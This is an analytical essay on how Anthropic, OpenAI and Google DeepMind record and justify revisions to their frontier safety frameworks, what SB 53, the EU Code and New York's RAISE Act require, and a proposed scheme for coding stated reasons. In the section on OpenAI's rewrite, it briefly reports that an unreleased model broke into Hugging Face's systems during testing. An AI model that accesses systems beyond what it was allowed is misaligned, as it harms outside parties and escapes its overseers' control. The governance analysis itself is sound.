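# Change Logs in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: Their Format and the Evidence They Cite

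## Frontier safety frameworks and the records of their revision

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it looks for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

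### What a framework contains

A framework begins with threat models, which describe who could use a model to cause harm and the steps they would take. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use a model to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon. The company then derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger calls for more protection, from the threat model. A model crosses this threshold once it can "significantly help" such people succeed.

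OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability it tracks. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to a severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

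Developers define almost all of these thresholds in words. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but METR found that most developers do not. How much help from a model counts as "significant" is a judgement, so a company can move a threshold by changing an adjective, and may sincerely regard the edit as a clarification.

The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, which the frameworks call elicitation, because a model that does badly on a careless prompt may do much better for a determined attacker.

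When a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply safeguards. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 set includes classifiers that screen for dangerous use, bug bounties for people who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI posted on 1 September 2026, rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, which triggered the requirement for safeguards during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

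The remaining part is governance, the rules about who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk assessments. The same two people propose changes to the RSP, including to the thresholds they have to work within. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board.

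### Why the companies keep revising them

Anthropic describes the RSP as a "living document". OpenAI used the same phrase in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the framework's second version. Google DeepMind promises to keep developing the FSF as it identifies new risks. METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks it compared, but capability thresholds in only nine.

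Companies have good reasons to keep their frameworks open to revision. A company that could not amend its framework would soon be tied to outdated tests, because it writes each threshold before any model has the ability in question, and often before anyone knows how to test for it. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 of its framework that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough.

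Anthropic's other reason concerns its rivals. Since February 2026, the RSP has separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a developer who paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. That reason for changing a commitment doesn't depend on having learned anything new about what models can do.

The first RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Such a commitment is worth little if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. When a company moves a threshold, can an outsider tell whether it learned something, tidied the wording or weakened a commitment?

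A single change can look like all three. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of the time limits for its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It explained in its change log that the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. On its web page, Anthropic (2026) added that the new text clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval, and that its latest evaluations had finished three days late under the old rule. The change can be read as a lesson from experience or as a company extending a deadline it had missed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the missed deadline, but it did not publish a before-and-after result that would let readers check whether the longer limit led to more thorough testing.

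### The versions so far

The three companies had published at least fifteen versions of their frameworks by December 2026. The table gives the effective date for each version of the RSP and the company's own date for the others, except for OpenAI's first version. That date comes from *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. "Redline" marks the versions for which Anthropic also published a copy showing every insertion and deletion.

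| Date | Anthropic: RSP | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | | |
| 18 December 2023 | | Beta | |
| 17 May 2024 | | | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | | |
| 4 February 2025 | | | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | | |
| 15 April 2025 | | 2 | |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 (redline) | | |
| 22 September 2025 | | | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 (full rewrite) | | |
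| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 (redline) | | |
| 17 April 2026 | | | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 (redline) | | |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 (redline) | | |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 (redline) | | |

Version 3.4 was still the current RSP on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its page. Google DeepMind's list ended at version 3.1 in July 2026, and the last column is confirmed only up to that point.

OpenAI has promised a successor to its April 2025 text but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. On 18 August the company disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two events pushed it there, by the account of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One was the finding that Astra might be at the Critical threshold.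 The other was a break-in: during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, confirms both and links to a separate account of each. That is evidence a reader can look up, although only the finished text will reveal whether OpenAI ties particular changes to it. When the company rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it did so under the existing framework. (OpenAI also has a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own section on how the company manages changes to it. Despite the similar name, it is not a version of the Preparedness Framework.)

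The version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor updates, but it added a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes. The number of versions is also a poor guide to how often a company changes its position. Anthropic issued five of its nine versions in less than five months of 2026, several with only a few changes. OpenAI has revised its framework once in three years, making all its changes together. A fair comparison requires counting the individual changes that each company names.

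### Where a company records a change

A company can record a change in a log inside the framework, on a web page of updates, in an announcement post or in a redline. Anthropic has used all four. The other two companies have documented their changes less fully.

Anthropic's change log takes up the last pages of the RSP and has a dated entry for every version since the first, so anyone who saves the document also saves its history. If the company reworded an old entry in a later version, a reader could find the change by comparing saved copies. But the company decides what each entry covers and how long it is. For version 2.0, Anthropic described eleven changes under separate headings. For version 3.0, a complete rewrite and the largest revision, it wrote the shortest entry, which has two sentences and refers the reader to a blog post.

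A web page can hold information other than changes to the text. Anthropic has used its page to record which safety goals it met, an update to its rules for employees who report violations, and four ways in which its evaluations fell short of the first RSP's requirements. These records help readers judge a revision by showing whether the company had the experience it cites. However, the owner of a web page can alter it at any time, and a visitor who kept no earlier copy has nothing to compare it with. The list on Google DeepMind's page gives only the number and date of each version, so readers have to consult the documents to learn what changed.

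The log and the page can also describe the same edit slightly differently. When Anthropic issued version 3.1, it wrote on the page that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. It said much the same in the log, but acknowledged that one of them, to the threshold for automated AI research, involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the page would probably think that edit was a minor cleanup.

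An announcement post gives a company the most room to explain a revision, but it is also publicity, and the company chooses the order and emphasis. OpenAI used a post to present its April 2025 revision as six "targeted improvements" that drew on its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field", but it did not name a test, an expert or a lesson. It included its decision to stop handling persuasion risks under the framework as a sub-point under the heading "Sharper capability categories", where a hurried reader could miss it. For the RSP's complete rewrite, Anthropic refers readers of its log to the announcement post. In that post, Anthropic (2026) offered to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes", which leaves open how much of the thinking it omitted.

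The redline is the only one of these records in which the company does not choose what to mention. It shows every altered word, so a reader can use it to check for changes omitted from the log and the post. But it does not explain the changes, and it is of little use for a rewrite, where nearly all the old text would appear crossed out beside nearly all the new. Anthropic published none for version 3.0, which was such a rewrite, and none accompanies 2.0 or 2.1. An outsider who has both versions can make a redline with ordinary software, which is one reason it matters that companies keep their old versions online.

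Anthropic has recently added another record of changes to its RSP. Its *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of its models, has a section on those made since the previous report.

A reader may need several of these records to follow one change. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It gave the same reason, in the same words, in both the log and the web page, that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A reader can compare the old and new wording in the redline to see which way the threshold moved. Anthropic mentions no test result, incident or expert advice in either entry, so a reader cannot tell whether it had learned something about the threat or only found a better way to describe it. To find out more, a reader has to know that the August report, published about three months later, has a subsection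 on that threshold.

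## What laws and company promises require of a change record

No law clearly required Anthropic to explain why it revised the novel weapons threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in May 2026. California had a statute on changes to safety frameworks by then, and the European Union had a code of practice, but Anthropic treats the RSP as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document. Two days after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI also separated its voluntary policy from the document it uses for legal compliance. A company's duty to record a change therefore depends on which document it edits.

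### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

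The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer will revisit and update it and any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

California requires nothing more of a change record. The developer doesn't have to list its changes, number the version, supply a redline or keep the old text online. It could comply by publishing a new document with a paragraph of reasons, and anyone who hadn't saved the previous version couldn't see which changes the paragraph justified. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then has to describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted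 text for five years.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so members of the public cannot sue over a justification they find inadequate. If employees who work on the most serious safety incidents reasonably believe their employer has broken the act, they can tell the Attorney General, and the employer may not retaliate. This protection could matter for change records because an insider is much more likely than a reader to know whether the published reason for a change was the real one.

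### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". Signing the Code is optional. A provider can sign it to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, or it can show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission could then request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

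The Code is stricter about change records than SB 53. With every update to its framework, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", a version number and the date. The Code has no exception for minor edits, so a signatory must log even a reworded footnote.

A signatory must also assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been seriously undermined. Such reasons could include a serious incident or near miss, or a model with materially new capabilities. The assessment must list each time the company departed from its framework and explain why. An example would be Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, which the company disclosed voluntarily. If the assessment shows that the framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay, but the Code does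 not require the changelog to cite the assessment.

Companies must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less. OpenAI calls its public document a "publicly available summary" of its EU framework, which suggests a fuller text exists. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. The rule that most clearly requires companies to give reasons may therefore produce a changelog that few people outside the company and the Commission read.

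A developer could easily overlook the changelog requirement. METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. The contents list of the August 2025 edition covers when to assess the framework and what an assessment should contain, but not a changelog. METR added one there in the November edition, which also takes account of SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

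New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after lawmakers rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Given that aim, the new transparency section probably includes a similar duty to justify material changes. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some other provisions as a marked departure from California's statute.

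New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to make and enforce rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. If that authority covers changes to frameworks, the department could specify what a company must explain and in how much detail. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the amended act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

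### What the companies promise

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". Anthropic also promises on its web page to log every future change there. Its deadline is shorter than California's 30 days, and its promises cover small changes as well as large ones. But Anthropic does not promise to give reasons for changes or to keep old versions of the RSP online, although it does keep them online in practice. It promises to keep old versions online only for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

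Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. The RSP has no equivalent sentence, though readers have more cause to worry about that kind of revision there. Anthropic also commits to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. If Anthropic counts keeping a change log as one of those procedures, the reviewer could check the log against the text.

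Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes more fully what should inform a revision. The company will review the framework at least once a year, drawing on its record of adherence, "relevant high-quality research", information shared through industry forums, and evaluation results, "as necessary". Those are good sources, and a change record that named them would give readers something to check. But Google DeepMind commits only to putting the assessment and the updated framework before its own governance bodies. The section on updates contains no promise to publish the assessment or to tell readers which source led to which change.

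OpenAI makes the most explicit promise to give reasons for changes, but it applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to document "changes and justifications for material updates" in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. Several senior staff, or the Safety Advisory Group, can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Two boards or their committees then see any material update. In the same document, OpenAI says only that it will continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

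| Text | Changes covered | What the company must record or has promised to record | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Material changes to the legally required framework | The new text and a justification | Published within 30 days |
| EU Code | Every update to the signatory's EU framework | How and why it changed, version number, date | Open to the AI Office within five business days |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Every change to the RSP | Differences from the previous version | On or before the effective date |
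| Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1 | None specified | No promise to publish a record | None |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Material updates to that document | Changes and justifications | Published within 30 days |

OpenAI's wording closely follows SB 53. It is narrower than the Code, which requires an entry even for an immaterial update. OpenAI may keep a more complete changelog in the version it gives the AI Office.

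### Which document the legal duty attaches to

SB 53 applies to a company's "frontier AI framework", and companies have taken it upon themselves to say which of their documents that is. The duty then works as follows:

1. The company names a document as its SB 53 framework. Anthropic named its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, and OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* the following May.
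2. If the company materially changes that document, it owes the public a justification.
3. If it changes some other safety policy, it owes a justification only when the change also leads it to make a material edit to the named document.

On that reading, Anthropic could have issued all five 2026 versions of its RSP without owing a legal justification for any of them, including the complete rewrite that came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for the removal in the new text. The compliance framework, as Anthropic described it two months earlier, covered cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, so Anthropic could remove those subjects from the RSP without changing the compliance framework.

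OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. OpenAI stopped handling persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it covers "harmful manipulation" in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It calls that approach exploratory and has not yet defined the risk levels.

The companies' view of which document counts as their framework may not be final. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, and a plain reading of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk would fit the RSP quite well. But the statute also requires a framework to cover ten listed subjects, and Anthropic states that it did not design the RSP to be comprehensive. A court would probably have to decide whether the RSP counts.

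OpenAI also writes that its two documents jointly describe its practices, and it refers readers of the *Frontier Governance Framework* to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it would change material that its legal framework relies on without changing the legal framework's own text. It is unclear whether that would count as modifying the legal framework.

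Both companies give reasons for the split. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on the measures and risks it considers most important, rather than expand it to cover "every obligation we face". It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something larger than the statute does, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a single document would need both definitions. OpenAI makes a similar point about definitions, and adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing thresholds that decide which models the law covers. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" in its announcement and said the new document applies relevant parts of it to particular legal duties.

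California can fine a developer for breaking its own SB 53 framework, so developers also have an incentive to put promises in a voluntary policy instead, though neither company mentions this. Using a voluntary policy could be good for safety if it lets a company set ambitious goals that its lawyers would otherwise strike out. But the company can then weaken those goals without a legal duty to explain.

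*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, argues that separate documents are unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision to keep one. A single document is better, at least for change records. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But Anthropic keeps that framework separate from its RSP, so the protection covers only the compliance framework. Anthropic did publish an explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause development from the RSP, but on its reading it did so voluntarily.

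Google DeepMind does not identify the FSF as its legal framework in the text, but appears to have written version 3.1 with the rules in mind. The conditions for an early review repeat the Code's wording almost exactly: "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Version 3.1 also adds a section on internal governance, one of the ten subjects in SB 53. If the FSF is the company's legal framework, the company must publish a justification for every material change to it, including changes to its capability thresholds.

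### Whether a reason is enough

SB 53 does not define a "material" change to a framework, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Adding or removing a capability threshold would surely qualify, and correcting a typing error would not. Most disputes will fall between these cases, as with Anthropic's edit to its AI research threshold in version 3.1. Anthropic presented that edit as less significant on its web page than in its log. If the edit had been to its compliance framework, the company could have cited the web page to argue that it owed no justification, and a critic could have cited the log to argue that it did.

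The statute does not define "justification" either, but the surrounding text suggests that a brief reason may be enough. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Lawmakers explicitly required evidence there, but not when a developer changes its framework. They also used "justification" for redactions, where it can hardly mean more than a reason.

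The Code also requires less of a changelog than of a forecast. When signatories forecast when their models will reach a higher level of risk, they must give justifications that include "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". A changelog need only describe how and why the framework changed. A reason as brief as Anthropic's for its May 2026 threshold change would probably meet both standards for change records.

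Regulators have an argument for demanding more. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, and its findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". The Code also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose. California's Attorney General could argue that a sentence that only restates a change in approving terms does not justify it. That argument seems right for the emptiest explanations, but it falls well short of establishing a duty to publish test results.

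SB 53 punishes some false explanations. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule isn't limited to the legal framework, so it could cover a false claim in the RSP's change log or in a post about the Preparedness Framework. But it also encourages vagueness, because a company takes on much less risk by appealing to "lessons from the field" than by citing a particular evaluation that the Attorney General can check.

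### Justifications published so far

None of the three companies appears to have published a justification that it says responds to SB 53 or the Code. Anthropic's explanations of its 2026 changes concern the RSP. OpenAI's legal framework was only six months old in early December. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policy pages, detected an edit to the framework's web page on 10 September, but OpenAI had only removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title.

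The nearest candidate is Google DeepMind's list of changes in FSF 3.1, published inside the framework in April 2026. It has a version number, a date and six bullet points. Five of the bullet points describe a change without explaining it. In the other, Google DeepMind states the purpose of tighter security, which is "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". A lenient regulator might accept that purpose as the justification for the change. The explanation for the new capability thresholds is in the body of the document, where Google DeepMind writes that they are meant to capture significant risks that appear before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

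OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could provide a clearer case. The company's legal framework has its own risk levels, and the highest one for cyber offence describes much the same abilities that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical. If OpenAI redefines Critical in the rewrite and makes a material change to the legal framework to match, it will have to publish a justification within 30 days. If it redefines Critical but does not change the legal framework, it will have two different definitions of its most dangerous cyber models and, by its own division between the two documents, no legal duty to explain the new one.

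## Classifying the reasons given for a change

A company can probably satisfy SB 53 or the EU Code by giving a one-line reason for a change, even without evidence. Neither these rules nor the published rubrics for grading frameworks provide a scale fine enough to compare how well the three companies support their revisions.

### Existing rubrics

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to guide the grader. Two indicators come close to covering change records. "Revisions" concerns whether the company keeps reviewing its framework and updates it where appropriate, and "Rationales" concerns whether the framework explains its commitments. A company that revised often and justified its current text could do well on both without explaining why it replaced the old text.

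SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, used a longer list, with 65 weighted criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against these criteria, with results from 8% to 34%. They warned that without change logs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. That is a good argument for grading change records, but their scores describe each framework at one point in time.

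The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six domains and covers many safety practices besides frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. An index that broad is unlikely to grade individual change records. METR noted whether each framework had a policy on updates but gave no scores.

The closest earlier work, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For each material change, it checked whether a reader of the company's own account would learn of it. It did not classify the reasons companies gave. No earlier tally of those reasons, or of the evidence behind them, appears to exist.

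### What to count

The unit of classification is the stated change, an alteration that the company itself names. A coder, the person doing the classifying, looks for stated changes in every change record for the twelve revisions that the three companies have published since their first versions. Companies often describe the same alteration in two places. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision has both an announcement post and a twelve-item log in an appendix. The coder counts an alteration once even if it appears in two places, and looks for reasons in both.

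The number of changes depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic described version 2.0 of its RSP under eleven headings, but Zhu counted individual commitments and found 79 material changes in the same revision. A count of stated changes therefore measures how well a company supports the changes it chose to mention. A company could improve its result by mentioning only the changes it can defend, so the count needs a separate check for omissions.

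Some lines, such as "minor edits for style or clarity" in Anthropic's log for version 3.1, don't name a specific change. The coder leaves these lines out.

The coder also ignores reasons that outsiders supply. Google DeepMind merged its misalignment and machine-learning research risk domains in version 3.1 of the FSF. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, supposes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar mitigations. This is a plausible reason for the merger, but Google DeepMind did not give it in its list of changes.

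The count also excludes changes to a company's separate legal documents. Anthropic's compliance framework has its own changelog, which Zhu reproduced. Anthropic revised that document three times between March and July 2026 and gave reasons each time, so it has justified changes to the text it treats as its SB 53 framework. In June it revised the document's novel weapons threshold for the same reason it had given for the RSP change in May, so including both documents would count one decision twice.

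### Reasons and support

Each stated change gets one main reason from this list.

| Main reason | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation result | The company cites what a test of a model showed |
| Incident | It cites a breach, a case of misuse or a near miss |
| Expert input | It cites advice from specialists |
| Research | It cites a study or a body of findings |
| Experience of running the policy | It cites what happened when staff applied the old rule |
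| Argument about a threat model | It argues from who or what could cause harm, and how |
| Legal requirement | It cites a law, a code or a regulator |
| Clarity | It wants the text to express an existing meaning better |
| Operational convenience | It wants a rule that is easier to follow |
| None given | It describes the change and stops |

The categories "experience" and "convenience" are easy to confuse because a company usually learns that a rule is inconvenient by applying it. The coder chooses "experience" only if the company claims that something happened under the old rule.

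The table has no separate row for arguments about competitors. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally goes under threat models because it is a claim about where the danger comes from, though a sceptic might call it an argument of convenience.

The coder then grades the support for the reason:

- **Checkable evidence:** the company identifies an evaluation result, incident, expert contribution or study well enough for a reader to look it up.
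- **Unnamed evidence:** the company appeals to experience, discussion or expertise but gives the reader nothing to look up.
- **No evidence:** the company gives a bare reason, or no reason.

A reason can be good and still get a low grade. In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that its ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that attackers who wanted help with weapons were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than by stealing the model. Readers can judge that argument, but Anthropic cited no test or study in its log entry, so the grade is "no evidence".

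A reason that only cites a law is also classified as "no evidence". A reader can look up the law but can't tell from it whether the change was good for safety. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and Zhu quotes its explanation as "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both set a yearly minimum, and both allow companies to do more.

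### Rules for hard cases

When a sentence describes several changes, the coder splits it wherever the company could have made one change without the other. The coder does not split a single change that applies to several risks.

An entry may also contain two reasons. The coder picks the one that the company connects most directly to the change and notes the other. For example, in version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic let its Risk Reports describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The main reason is convenience, because Anthropic expected the change to make its high standard of thoroughness easier to meet, without adding recent developments at short notice. The coder notes thoroughness as the other reason.

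If a log entry only links to a post, as Anthropic's does for version 3.0, the coder treats the post as the entry. This makes the count less certain, because prose often doesn't show where one change ends and the next begins. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and three separately listed items, compared with 86 material changes.

Posts can also change after publication, so the coder has to save a dated copy. Google DeepMind issued no press release for version 3.1, but on the day it published that version, it updated *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had announced version 3.0. A coder looking for the reasons behind version 3.1 has to read that post as well.

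The hardest entries to classify are those in which a company calls a change a clarification but alters the substance. The coder records clarity as the reason, since that is what the company gave, and flags the entry. Zhu offers a workable test for substance. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

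Version 2.1 of the RSP clearly fails this test. Anthropic described the update in the log as one that "clarifies" which thresholds call for stronger safeguards, but also listed a new threshold. Flagging the mismatch doesn't imply bad faith, and a new threshold may well make a policy stricter. But without the flag, a tally would count the new threshold with changes that only tidied the wording.

### Three entries worked in full

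**Evaluation cadence, RSP 2.0.** One stated change lengthens the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic's explanation begins with "We found that", a claim about what happened under the old rule, so the main reason is experience of running the policy.

The support is unnamed evidence, because Anthropic doesn't identify an evaluation that suffered. The company disclosed on its web page that it missed a deadline, which shows that the deadline was hard to meet but is only weak evidence that it made the testing worse. A generous coder might still accept the missed deadline as checkable evidence.

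For RSP 3.2, Anthropic wrote one sentence about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Anthropic could have made any of these changes without the others, so the coder counts three changes.

All three changes get "none given" and "no evidence". Anthropic wrote that it "formalizes" the briefings, which suggests that they were already happening, but the word describes the change without explaining it. All three appear to strengthen oversight of the company, so a missing reason isn't a sign that a company has weakened its policy. Companies may feel less need to explain changes that few people would object to.

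**Security levels, FSF 3.1.** Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+" in order "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". The change-log bullet covers three risk domains, but it counts as one stated change because the company made the same alteration to each. The new level adds measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

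Google DeepMind names the people it wants to stop, so its main reason is an argument about a threat model. A stricter coder could object that stopping insiders only describes what the new level does, and record no reason. The grade is "no evidence" either way, because the company cites no theft, test or study in the bullet. Elsewhere in the framework, it links to a report by RAND, a research organisation, that defines the security levels, but it doesn't use the report to explain why it moved up.

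### Why the result is a range

These three entries contain five stated changes. None has checkable evidence on a strict reading, but one does on a generous reading of the cadence entry. A result like this is best reported as a lowest and a highest count. The lowest count includes only changes that fit a category on every reasonable reading, and the highest includes all changes that fit on at least one.

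A confidence interval would describe a different kind of uncertainty, which is how far a sample might differ from the population it came from. The count here is a census rather than a sample, because the coder reads the records for every revision that the three companies have published.

Zhu also had a census but reported intervals, treating the revisions as one outcome of a process that could have gone differently. This makes sense for predicting the next revision, but for describing what companies have already done, how changes are classified matters much more. On a strict reading, Zhu found that companies failed to identify 64% of their material changes, with an interval from 59% to 69%. On a lenient reading, which gave companies credit for naming the general area of a change, the figure was 30%.

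The lenient figure also depended heavily on how carefully the coder applied the rules. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases under readings fixed in advance. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

### Testing the scheme with a second coder

A second coder would work from the same written rules without seeing the original answers. Each coder would first split the records into stated changes. They would then compare their lists and agree on one, so that both classify the same changes, and classify those changes separately.

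The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the coders agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders grade 50 changes. Each finds some evidence behind 15 of them and none behind 35. They agree on 40 changes, 10 with evidence and 30 without, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 40/50, or 0.80. By chance, both would find evidence 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, and both would find none 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means that the coders' 80% agreement is only about halfway between chance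 and perfect agreement.

Zhu used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for which values below 0.667 are too low to support even tentative conclusions. Two second coders scored only 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's answers on whether a company had announced a change, partly announced it or left it out. Most of their disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. Coders could also disagree about whether evidence is unnamed or checkable, since that too depends on how much detail is enough.

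Both measures can be misleading when nearly all cases fall into one category. In one of Zhu's checks, coders agreed in 93% of cases on whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43 because almost all the changes were material, which made chance agreement high. Similarly, if most stated changes have no evidence behind them, kappa could be low even though the coders rarely disagree. The coders should therefore publish their disagreements along with the score.

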